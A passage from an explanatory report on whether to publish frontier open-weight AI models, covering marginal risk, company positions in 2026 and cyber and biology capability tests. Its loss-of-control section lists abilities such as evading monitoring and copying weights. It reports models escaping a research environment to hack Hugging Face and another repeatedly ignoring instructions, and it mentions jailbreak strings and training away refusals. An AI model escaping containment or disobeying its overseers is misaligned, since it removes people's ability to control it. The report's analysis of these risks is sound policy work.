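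Moonshot's results come from one internal test, and the company reported no attempt to restore the lost skill through further training. Its comparison suggests that the missing data accounts for 9.5 points, so someone with similar data and enough computing power could perhaps regain them. Maier nevertheless welcomed the comparison as rare and suggested that other developers could be asked for the same figures. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would also need the version trained on unfiltered data to measure the effect of the filtering.

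## The argument over publishing frontier weights

Most safeguards are lost once a model's weights are public, so a developer has to decide before the release whether the possible harm outweighs the benefits. In July 2026 the US government faced a similar decision about Chinese open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that the Trump administration was considering banning them just as Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights. Much of the disagreement, then and earlier, is about how much additional harm a release would cause.

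### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, tools and information. If criminals would break into 100 hospital networks in a year without the release and 103 with it, the marginal risk is three break-ins. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it, one kind of misuse at a time:

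1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

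The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. For example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk.

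Kapoor and colleagues used the same method and found considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were already using to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, but a fine-tuned model let people with no skill do it on a phone.

How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. It may add a lot compared with a world without AI, less compared with selling the same model as a closed service, and almost nothing compared with last month's best open model. That last comparison can make a long series of releases look harmless. If ten releases each add three break-ins a year, no single publisher has added many, but together they have added 30 a year. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't count dangers that nobody has thought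 of.

### One attack, two models

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to software that searches for security flaws. The table extends their example to a criminal gang that wants to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. The middle column largely follows their analysis, which covered models of Llama 2's generation. The last column is for a hypothetical published model that can carry out the whole attack alone. Closed models can already do this in simulations. According to Lokmat Times' *AI is changing cyber offense and defense* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute announced that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attacks from start to finish.

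| Step | Llama 2-level model | Model that can attack a network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Skilled attackers use the model to help find a flaw | Unskilled attackers have the model attack many hospitals at once |
| Existing risk | Free tools already help skilled attackers find flaws | The same tools exist, but they need a skilled operator |
| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws | The same, but hospitals planned them for fewer attacks |
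| Evidence of added risk | No known case of success by criminals | Complete attacks in simulations |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the model to find flaws too | Defenders still can, but must also install the fixes quickly |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep the better tools and use them | Real networks are about as easy to attack as simulated ones |
| Marginal risk | Low | Probably high, unless an equally capable model is already public |

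In the Llama 2 case, attackers already had programs such as Metasploit, a free kit for testing a network's defences. Criminals advertised AI tools for finding flaws, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. Keeping the model closed would not have helped much, because security professionals also look for flaws, and a developer could hardly tell their requests from a criminal's.

Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. A model that replaces the skilled intruder puts that assumption in doubt. The gang then needs computing power more than expertise, and can attack as many hospitals as its machines can handle. Monitoring also becomes more valuable, because using a model for hours inside a hospital's network looks much more suspicious than asking it one question about a flaw. The developer of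 a closed model could notice this and cut off the gang, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not.

The size of the risk is uncertain, partly because a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one where staff respond to alarms. The risk a publisher adds also depends on the order of releases, since the first to publish such a model adds most of the risk and another that releases an equally good one a month later adds little.

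### The case for withholding

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, thought that open release had done more good than harm up to then, and that the models of 2023 were probably not yet capable enough for the most extreme risks. Their argument was about the models they expected soon. It rests on four premises:

- The model gives people a serious new ability to cause harm.
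- People can remove its safeguards.
- Nobody can undo the release.
- Defences will not adapt in time.

If all four are true, they concluded, the developer should keep the weights private, at least at first.

Critics doubt that models add serious abilities, partly because earlier warnings were wrong. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert recalled that many people had expected open models to become too dangerous between GPT-2 and GPT-4 by flooding the world with disinformation. This did not happen, because producing text was not what held propagandists back. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar point about biology, citing two studies in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack. They added that information may not be the main obstacle. These are good objections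 to warnings about models that mainly supply information, but they are weaker when a model does the work itself, as in the network attack.

Hardly anyone disputes that people can remove an open model's safeguards. Removing them is also cheap. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 70B cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that renting the chips to run it cost about $4 an hour. The usual objection is that closed models are not safe either, because users find prompts that get around the refusals and thieves may steal the weights. Seger and colleagues described an attack in which researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Bard. So the safeguards on closed models were weaker than they looked, and open weights had helped to break them. But the developer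 of a closed model can block such a string once it learns of it and ban the people who use it.

The permanence of a release matters most for the first model with a particular dangerous ability. Some object that models become obsolete, as the first LLaMA has. But people ignore LLaMA because they can download better models, so whatever harm it made possible is still possible.

The fourth premise is the hardest to judge. Seger and colleagues drew on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing tends to help defenders if many people can work on a fix, the fix solves the problem completely and it reaches everyone easily. Ordinary software often meets these conditions, since a browser's maker can fix a flaw and send the fix to all users overnight. Flaws in an AI model are harder to fix because nobody fully understands how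 the model works, and users who like the forbidden behaviour will refuse the update. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that publishing would help attackers more than defenders as models improved.

That reasoning concerns flaws in the AI model, but defenders can also use a model to fix flaws in other software, where they have some advantages. The investor David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, wrote that AI does not create such flaws ("The bugs are already in the code") and that finding and patching them would make systems stronger. Defenders also know their own systems better than an intruder does. But by 2026, according to Aspen Digital, defenders were held back by the work of checking reported flaws, the limited time of software maintainers, and the speed at which organisations could install fixes, and no longer by finding the flaws.

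Biology is probably worse for defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. So the fourth premise is fairly weak for a web browser that updates itself, stronger for an old hospital machine, and strongest for a new virus.

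Seger and colleagues also argued that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in safer ways. A developer can release successively larger versions through an API and watch how people use each one, give selected researchers the weights, or build a research API that allows more experiments than the public one. But competitors may gain customers during a slow release, and weights sent to selected researchers can leak, as LLaMA's did within about a week. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise recommends selective openness for advanced models instead of a single rule for all of them.

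### Loss of control

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it, whereas in misuse a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues left loss of control out of their analysis as speculative. Seger and colleagues called it more speculative than misuse, but listed abilities that could lead to it, such as evading monitoring, obtaining money and computing power without permission, and copying its own weights to other machines.

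Publishing the weights would make such a model harder to contain. Copies would already be on thousands of computers, so the model would not need to copy itself out of a laboratory. No single organisation could shut down all the copies or read their logs, and some owners would remove, perhaps by accident, the training that kept the model obedient. The forum essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* therefore argues that the risks of open models are much harder to reduce, even if those models lag behind.

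Keeping a model closed does not guarantee control over it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and added monitoring. The most capable models are usually closed and often unreleased, so a new ability to escape would probably appear inside a laboratory before it appeared in a model anyone could download.

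Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post that takes a neutral view of open models, similarly argues that hobbyists with open weights are not undermining a solution the big companies already have, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If those companies did find a solution, the post argues, their trustworthy models would still be about six months ahead of any dangerous open model and could help people prepare.

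Withholding the weights protects better against misuse than against loss of control. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse to serve criminals, as closed developers already do with some success, but it can stop a runaway model only if it can contain its own systems.

### Meta's and Mistral's reasons

In the letter he published alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg gave business reasons for releasing the weights as well as public-interest ones. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI. If many developers used Llama, they would produce tools and cheaper chips for it, which would benefit Meta. Meta earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it lost less by giving Llama away than OpenAI would have lost by giving away its own models. He also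 expected so much competition that no single model would give Meta a lasting advantage.

Zuckerberg divided the risks into accidents and deliberate harm. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because more people could examine them. He expected large institutions to be able to counter criminals and other small groups because they would have the same models and more computing power. He did not think closing models would keep them from hostile states, whose spies could steal the weights.

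The argument about computing power is reasonable for spam or fraud, where a large company can check every message automatically. It works less well where one successful attack is enough, as with a virus, because a defender with a thousand times the attacker's computing power still has to make and distribute a vaccine. Spies are a real problem for closed developers, but a theft would give the weights to one government rather than to everyone, as publishing does.

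A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. On 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg still wanted to spread the benefits as widely as possible, so the statement narrowed his position without reversing it. Meta later released Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder models closed, which fits this reading but also fits a simpler explanation, that Meta now had a model it could sell.

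Mistral has said less about safety. When it released its first model in 2023, it presented open models as an alternative to an emerging oligopoly in AI and as something businesses could adapt to their own needs. In July 2026 it signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter whose other signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The letter's main points about competition and customers' control match what Mistral had been telling its own customers, though as a French company it had little reason to care about American leadership.

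### The case for publishing

The July letter admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argued that the benefits justify the risks, and that having only a few closed models would also be dangerous.

One benefit of publishing weights is that no small group of companies controls the technology. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it may discuss, but anyone with an open model's weights can change that. Kapoor and colleagues compared relying on a single model to relying on Intel's processors, in which one design flaw exposed a huge number of computers at once. But open models can become just as dominant, as Alibaba's Qwen has among new derivatives on Hugging Face. According to Kahn, Amodei also objected that people still need a great deal of computing power to train and run open models, so publishing them only partly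 spreads control. That is true of the largest models, though their users can at least choose between hosts.

Open weights also let researchers study a model without its developer's permission. They need the weights to examine its internal calculations, and some need a model without safety filters, for instance to realistically simulate how people behave online, including how they insult each other. Kannekanti and colleagues could switch off Mistral 7B's attention window only because they had the weights.

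Seger and colleagues replied that a developer could give trusted outsiders similar access privately. But then the developer chooses its own critics, unless a government makes the rules. A better reply is that researchers can do much of this work on non-frontier models. How well that works depends on whether the dangerous behaviour also appears in those models, and Seger and colleagues noted that some abilities appear only in more advanced ones.

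Cybersecurity defenders have a practical interest in openness. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* reported that 100 cybersecurity experts signed a letter after Washington restricted a frontier model. They argued that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models anyway. Closed developers can instead offer defenders early access. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let partner companies use a preview of its Mythos model to look for flaws in their software, and by May 2026 they had found more than ten thousand, according to Aspen Digital. Early access gives the chosen partners a head start that publishing the weights would not, but a small hospital's security team is unlikely to be among them.

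Independence became a stronger argument in June 2026. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to the national security website Lawfare, but the British government then began to study how losing access to American models would affect the country. No foreign government can switch off a model that is already on British servers, but it can still block the next version or the chips needed to run it. China may withhold new versions, since Beijing was reportedly considering limits on overseas access to its best open models.

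Finally, supporters of release say that withholding weights achieves nothing because others will publish anyway. In August 2026, Sacks argued that restrictions on open models would not stop Chinese laboratories from releasing theirs (Benzinga, 2026). This is a claim about marginal risk. If a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model in three months, publishing now adds only three months of exposure. The added harm may be small, but it isn't zero, and defenders may need those months.

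The argument also works only for companies that follow others, because the first to publish a model with a new dangerous ability cannot point to existing models that already have it. If every company expects the others to publish, each may release a model that all of them would have preferred to hold back. That expectation could also be wrong, for example if Beijing restricted Chinese models.

### Positions in 2026

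In a post that Kahn quotes, Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, he warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if America slows itself down, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He opposed having federal agencies approve models before release, but accepted "targeted" measures against particular risks.

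Amodei rejects the first half of that summary. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or foreign armies, and would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and stricter controls on chips and large-scale distillation. He refused to sign on to the July letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Sacks and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to hold up a release, open or not.

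In a 2025 post, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "a balance between open and closed models" and credited closed ones with preventing misuse (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July 2026 that "having more models is a good thing". Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, objected to open-weight models on economic grounds. He called them "inherently decelerationist" because investors will not pay billions for a training run if a free model soon matches the result (cloudmagazin, 2026). He also suggested that the government create legal uncertainty around Chinese open models, but withdrew the suggestion after criticism (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models*, 2026).

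Ball's objection is about the speed of progress, not safety, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could see it as an argument for open models. OpenAI still signed the July letter, as did Google, which also sells mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), went further than the American companies. In an internal memo that The Next Web describes, he wrote that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible, and that real security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. In the parts of the memo that became public, he did not explain how participation would stop someone from misusing a model at home. His view is close to the one Zuckerberg held in 2024. His interests are similar too, because free models have made Zhipu known around the world.

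Nearly all of these positions suit the business interests of the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Zhipu wants foreign users, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models that open ones undercut. Forlini doubted that any of them was entirely sincere. But an argument may be right even if the company making it profits from it, and Anthropic opposed a ban that would have hurt its competitors.

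### Lag as warning time

Some people accept that dangerous abilities will reach open models and want to use the time before then to strengthen defences. *New Sages Unrivalled* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), which Ball wrote before joining OpenAI, predicted that actors hostile to the United States would have models as capable as Mythos within a year or two. Ball thought that no rule could prevent this and that only stronger defences could soften the effect. In May 2026 Sacks expected all frontier models, including Chinese ones, to match Mythos's hacking skill in about six months, and he too wanted defenders to have access first.

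On this view, closed models give early warning. The developer of a closed model finds that it can break into networks, tells the government and gives the model to the companies whose software is at risk. They fix the flaws, and their customers install the fixes. By the time an open model with the same ability appears, the easiest targets are gone. Publishing weights is therefore acceptable if it comes late enough for this to happen.

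This works only if the lag is longer than the time needed to notice the danger and prepare for it. Suppose software companies need two months to fix the flaws and hospitals need three more to install the fixes, so the defences take five months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in early 2026, which would bring the open model a month too soon. It estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber capability, which would let the hospitals finish one or two months early. If the developer shares the model privately before its public release, defenders gain that time as well.

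Several things could shrink or eliminate this margin. An open developer could catch up faster than usual, as Moonshot did when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind. Spies or criminals could steal the closed model's weights, leaving no lag. Closed developers might also slow down for safety reasons while open ones continued, which would shorten the warning when the closed companies were most worried.

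Defenders may also get little done in the months of warning. When Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign defenders couldn't use them for part of that time. Lambert asked how much of the most important software people could fix during months of private access to a model like Mythos, and what would never get fixed. Old equipment whose maker has gone out of business will still have its flaws after any realistic lag. Amodei estimated that a defence against biological weapons would take several years, which would make a lag of four or six months far too short.

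The warning also depends on someone recognising the danger in the closed model. Seger and colleagues noted that users sometimes discover new abilities many months after a release by writing better prompts or connecting the model to other software. If the closed model's testers miss an ability, the warning time can run out before anyone knows it has started.

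## What tests of open models near the frontier have found

Developers, governments and security firms have tested open models for misuse in two main ways. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without one. In a capability test, the model tries the task alone, usually against a copy of real software or a simulated network. Uplift studies come closer to measuring marginal risk, because they compare the model with what people can already do. Capability tests are easier to repeat and provide most of the evidence from 2026.

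### Llama 3 compared with the internet

Meta ran two uplift studies for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that in the first, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of them experienced in hacking, attempted a hacking exercise with only the internet, then a different exercise of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice should have improved their results with it, so the order of the exercises probably did not hide a benefit from the model.

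In the second study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The teams had either no formal training or a moderate amount. The control teams used only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, connected to web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists then scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, and Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of helping such attacks.

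A difference that is not statistically significant could be due to chance, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. Meta chose the number of teams after a preliminary study but published neither that number nor the scores, so readers cannot tell how large a benefit the study could have missed.

Meta also had its models try on their own to break into a computer with known flaws. The 70-billion-parameter model made 20 attempts and the 405-billion-parameter model made 23. They identified the services running on the machine but never broke in.

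### gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning

Meta did not report testing a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to cause harm, although anyone with the weights could make one. OpenAI tried to measure this worst case before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a well-equipped attacker. They used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

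Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but it had more expertise and computing power than most attackers would. The results hold for the training methods of 2025, and someone may find better ones while the weights are still in circulation.

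Open models were improving quickly at hacking by then. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several of them alongside Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. Llama 3.1 405B had scored 8% on Cybench, a set of security challenges, according to Epoch AI's data. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.7%, Kimi K2 Thinking 40.0% and gpt-oss 49.5%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking came closer to GPT-5 on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, with 50.5% against 65.6%.

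### Kimi K3 in July 2026

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In each task, the model must turn a given flaw into an exploit, a working attack that uses it. The benchmark records how far the model gets, and the highest milestone is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target.

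The other test used The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that represents a company with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Most of the results below come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), and the exact ExploitBench scores come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

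| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench, highest milestone | Not stated | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, full attacks | Not stated | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, and a difference as large as 0 against 20 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two institutes concluded from its one full attack that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if told to and given initial access. Four closed models had done this before.

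The table compares what the models can do, but the testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards to reduce refusals. They didn't need to do this with Kimi K3, so in practice an attacker might have got more help from it, even though it is the weaker model. The assessment was also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability used only ExploitBench.

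Irregular, a private security firm, came to similar conclusions. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model could keep track of a long attack across several systems and recover from setbacks. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of challenges in the same set but solved none. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

### The lag in hacking ability

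How long defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, which can differ from how far they lag in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that this model, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by four months in hacking and six months overall.

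AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a similar figure with 70 short tasks. The easiest need only a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran models ten times each on a cyber range called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 compared less well. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it had few ranges, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or may have lost track during a long task.

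In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Estimate | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models of January to September 2025 | Not stated | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
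| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | Not stated | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates for 2026 overlap, and all fall within a lag of four to seven months. They do not show whether open models lag further in hacking than in other areas. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, whereas CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

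AISI's figures suggest that open models' lag behind closed ones shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026. But the closed models in its comparison all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match those two.

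Open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

### GLM-5.3 and flaws in real software

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that the model could develop complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done in April. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in the comparison. The exact percentages matter little, though, because anyone with the weights can train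 the refusals away.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting an attack as solved after one success shows what a patient attacker might achieve, but it overstates the model's reliability. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is more relevant to loss of control than to misuse.

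The browser Firefox was a more realistic target. Its developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes. For six recent releases, the model produced an attack that could read files and steal passwords from a person who opened a malicious web page. Epoch AI put the cost at roughly $1,000 per release.

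Ament and colleagues attacked real software, but only on computers they controlled. A criminal would still have to bring people to the page before their browsers updated, and Mozilla could make this harder by shortening the delay. Still, the result weakens the hope that defenders can use that delay to repair their software quietly. Every fix they publish gives attackers information about the flaw, and an open model can now use that information before some updates arrive.

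### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* described the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed, restricted-access model from June. AISI compared the two on three new ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the tests worked. In Doing Life, the model starts inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and has to complete 23 steps. In the advanced version, it starts outside with no password and faces machines with up-to-date software and one deliberately vulnerable website. The hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, has no planted weakness, and a security review found no known way in. The testers disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1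 Pro as Moonshot offered it.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, full attacks | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average step reached | 20 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 full attack in 10 attempts | No full attack; step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These samples are too small to show which model is better. If both models had a 25% chance of completing Doing Life, their totals would differ in about four out of five such comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. The tests could therefore have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. The average number of steps is better evidence that the models are close, because it also counts the steps completed in failed attempts.

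The failures on Zero Energy are also inconclusive, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of breaking in on each attempt would still fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run they completed, so the best closed models were plainly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. It performed this well even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training, as Constantin reported. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, put the cost of each successful attack at about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version.

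Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed nearly two weeks later. AISI concluded that the lag it had estimated in July had "broadly held". Open models had therefore not fallen further behind, at least on these ranges, despite the large advances of spring 2026. The testers did not measure exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest in July.

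If the lag between closed and open models stays the same, the models people can download will still become more dangerous each year, because closed models keep improving. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If that forecast holds for network attacks, people will then be able to download models that can solve Zero Energy.

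### Simulated networks and real ones

A cyber range tests whether a model can link the steps of an attack without a person's help. Earlier models could often do single steps, but a person had to decide what to try next. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, could sometimes carry out the whole attack alone, including getting past ordinary antivirus software.

AISI's ranges had nobody watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Both versions of Doing Life contained a route the designers knew would work, and none of the three ranges used cloud services, which many companies rely on. The results therefore apply best to organisations that resemble the range, such as a small clinic with antivirus software but no security staff. Three successes in ten attempts do not mean that the model could break into 30% of companies.

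The ranges may also understate the danger. AISI did not fine-tune the open models it tested in July or otherwise try to get the most out of them, and it thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. A human attacker can step in when the model gets stuck. Criminals do not need a high success rate if they can attack thousands of networks cheaply and do not care which one they enter.

After breaking in, a gang that wants a ransom still has to negotiate, collect the money and avoid arrest, and no range measures these steps. How much harm a model causes also depends on how many criminals adopt it, which only evidence from real attacks can show.

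### Recorded misuse

The best-documented crimes with open models involve images, especially the sexual pictures of real people that Kapoor and colleagues used as their example of considerable marginal risk. Fewer cases involve language models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that one of the chatbots offered to criminals under the name WormGPT ran on Mistral's Mixtral, and another on the closed model Grok. The following month, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that was emailed to government offices and used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write its commands. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

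The Ukrainian case involved an open model, but the software used it through Hugging Face's service, where the host could have cut off access. The attackers also hardly needed the model, since a programmer could have written the same commands in advance.

For a study, researchers at New York University built prototype ransomware that used gpt-oss to write its code. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the ransomware, and the researchers then explained that it was their prototype.

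Closed models have a longer record of misuse, partly because their developers can see it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. Anthropic discovered this by monitoring its service, and banned the accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, the victims might never have learned which model was used. The small number of known cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that they cause little harm, though it is stronger evidence that the early ones did not cause a large and visible wave of attacks.

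### Evidence on biology

The 2026 tests described above measured hacking, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions from its results about other abilities. For biological weapons, the main direct evidence on open models is still Meta's study of Llama 3 and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, and both models are now far behind the frontier.

Developers of closed models have since become more concerned. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 matches the general ability of GPT-5.2, which came out after Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Open models have therefore probably passed the general level at which the two companies decided they needed extra protection, though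 a model can be strong overall and still know less biology.

A laboratory experiment gives some reason for caution about these warnings. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks related to work with viruses. All had the internet, and some also had language models. About 5% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain these differences. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. It also tested beginners with the models of 2025, rather than trained biologists with those of late 2026.

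## How governments and companies decide what may be released

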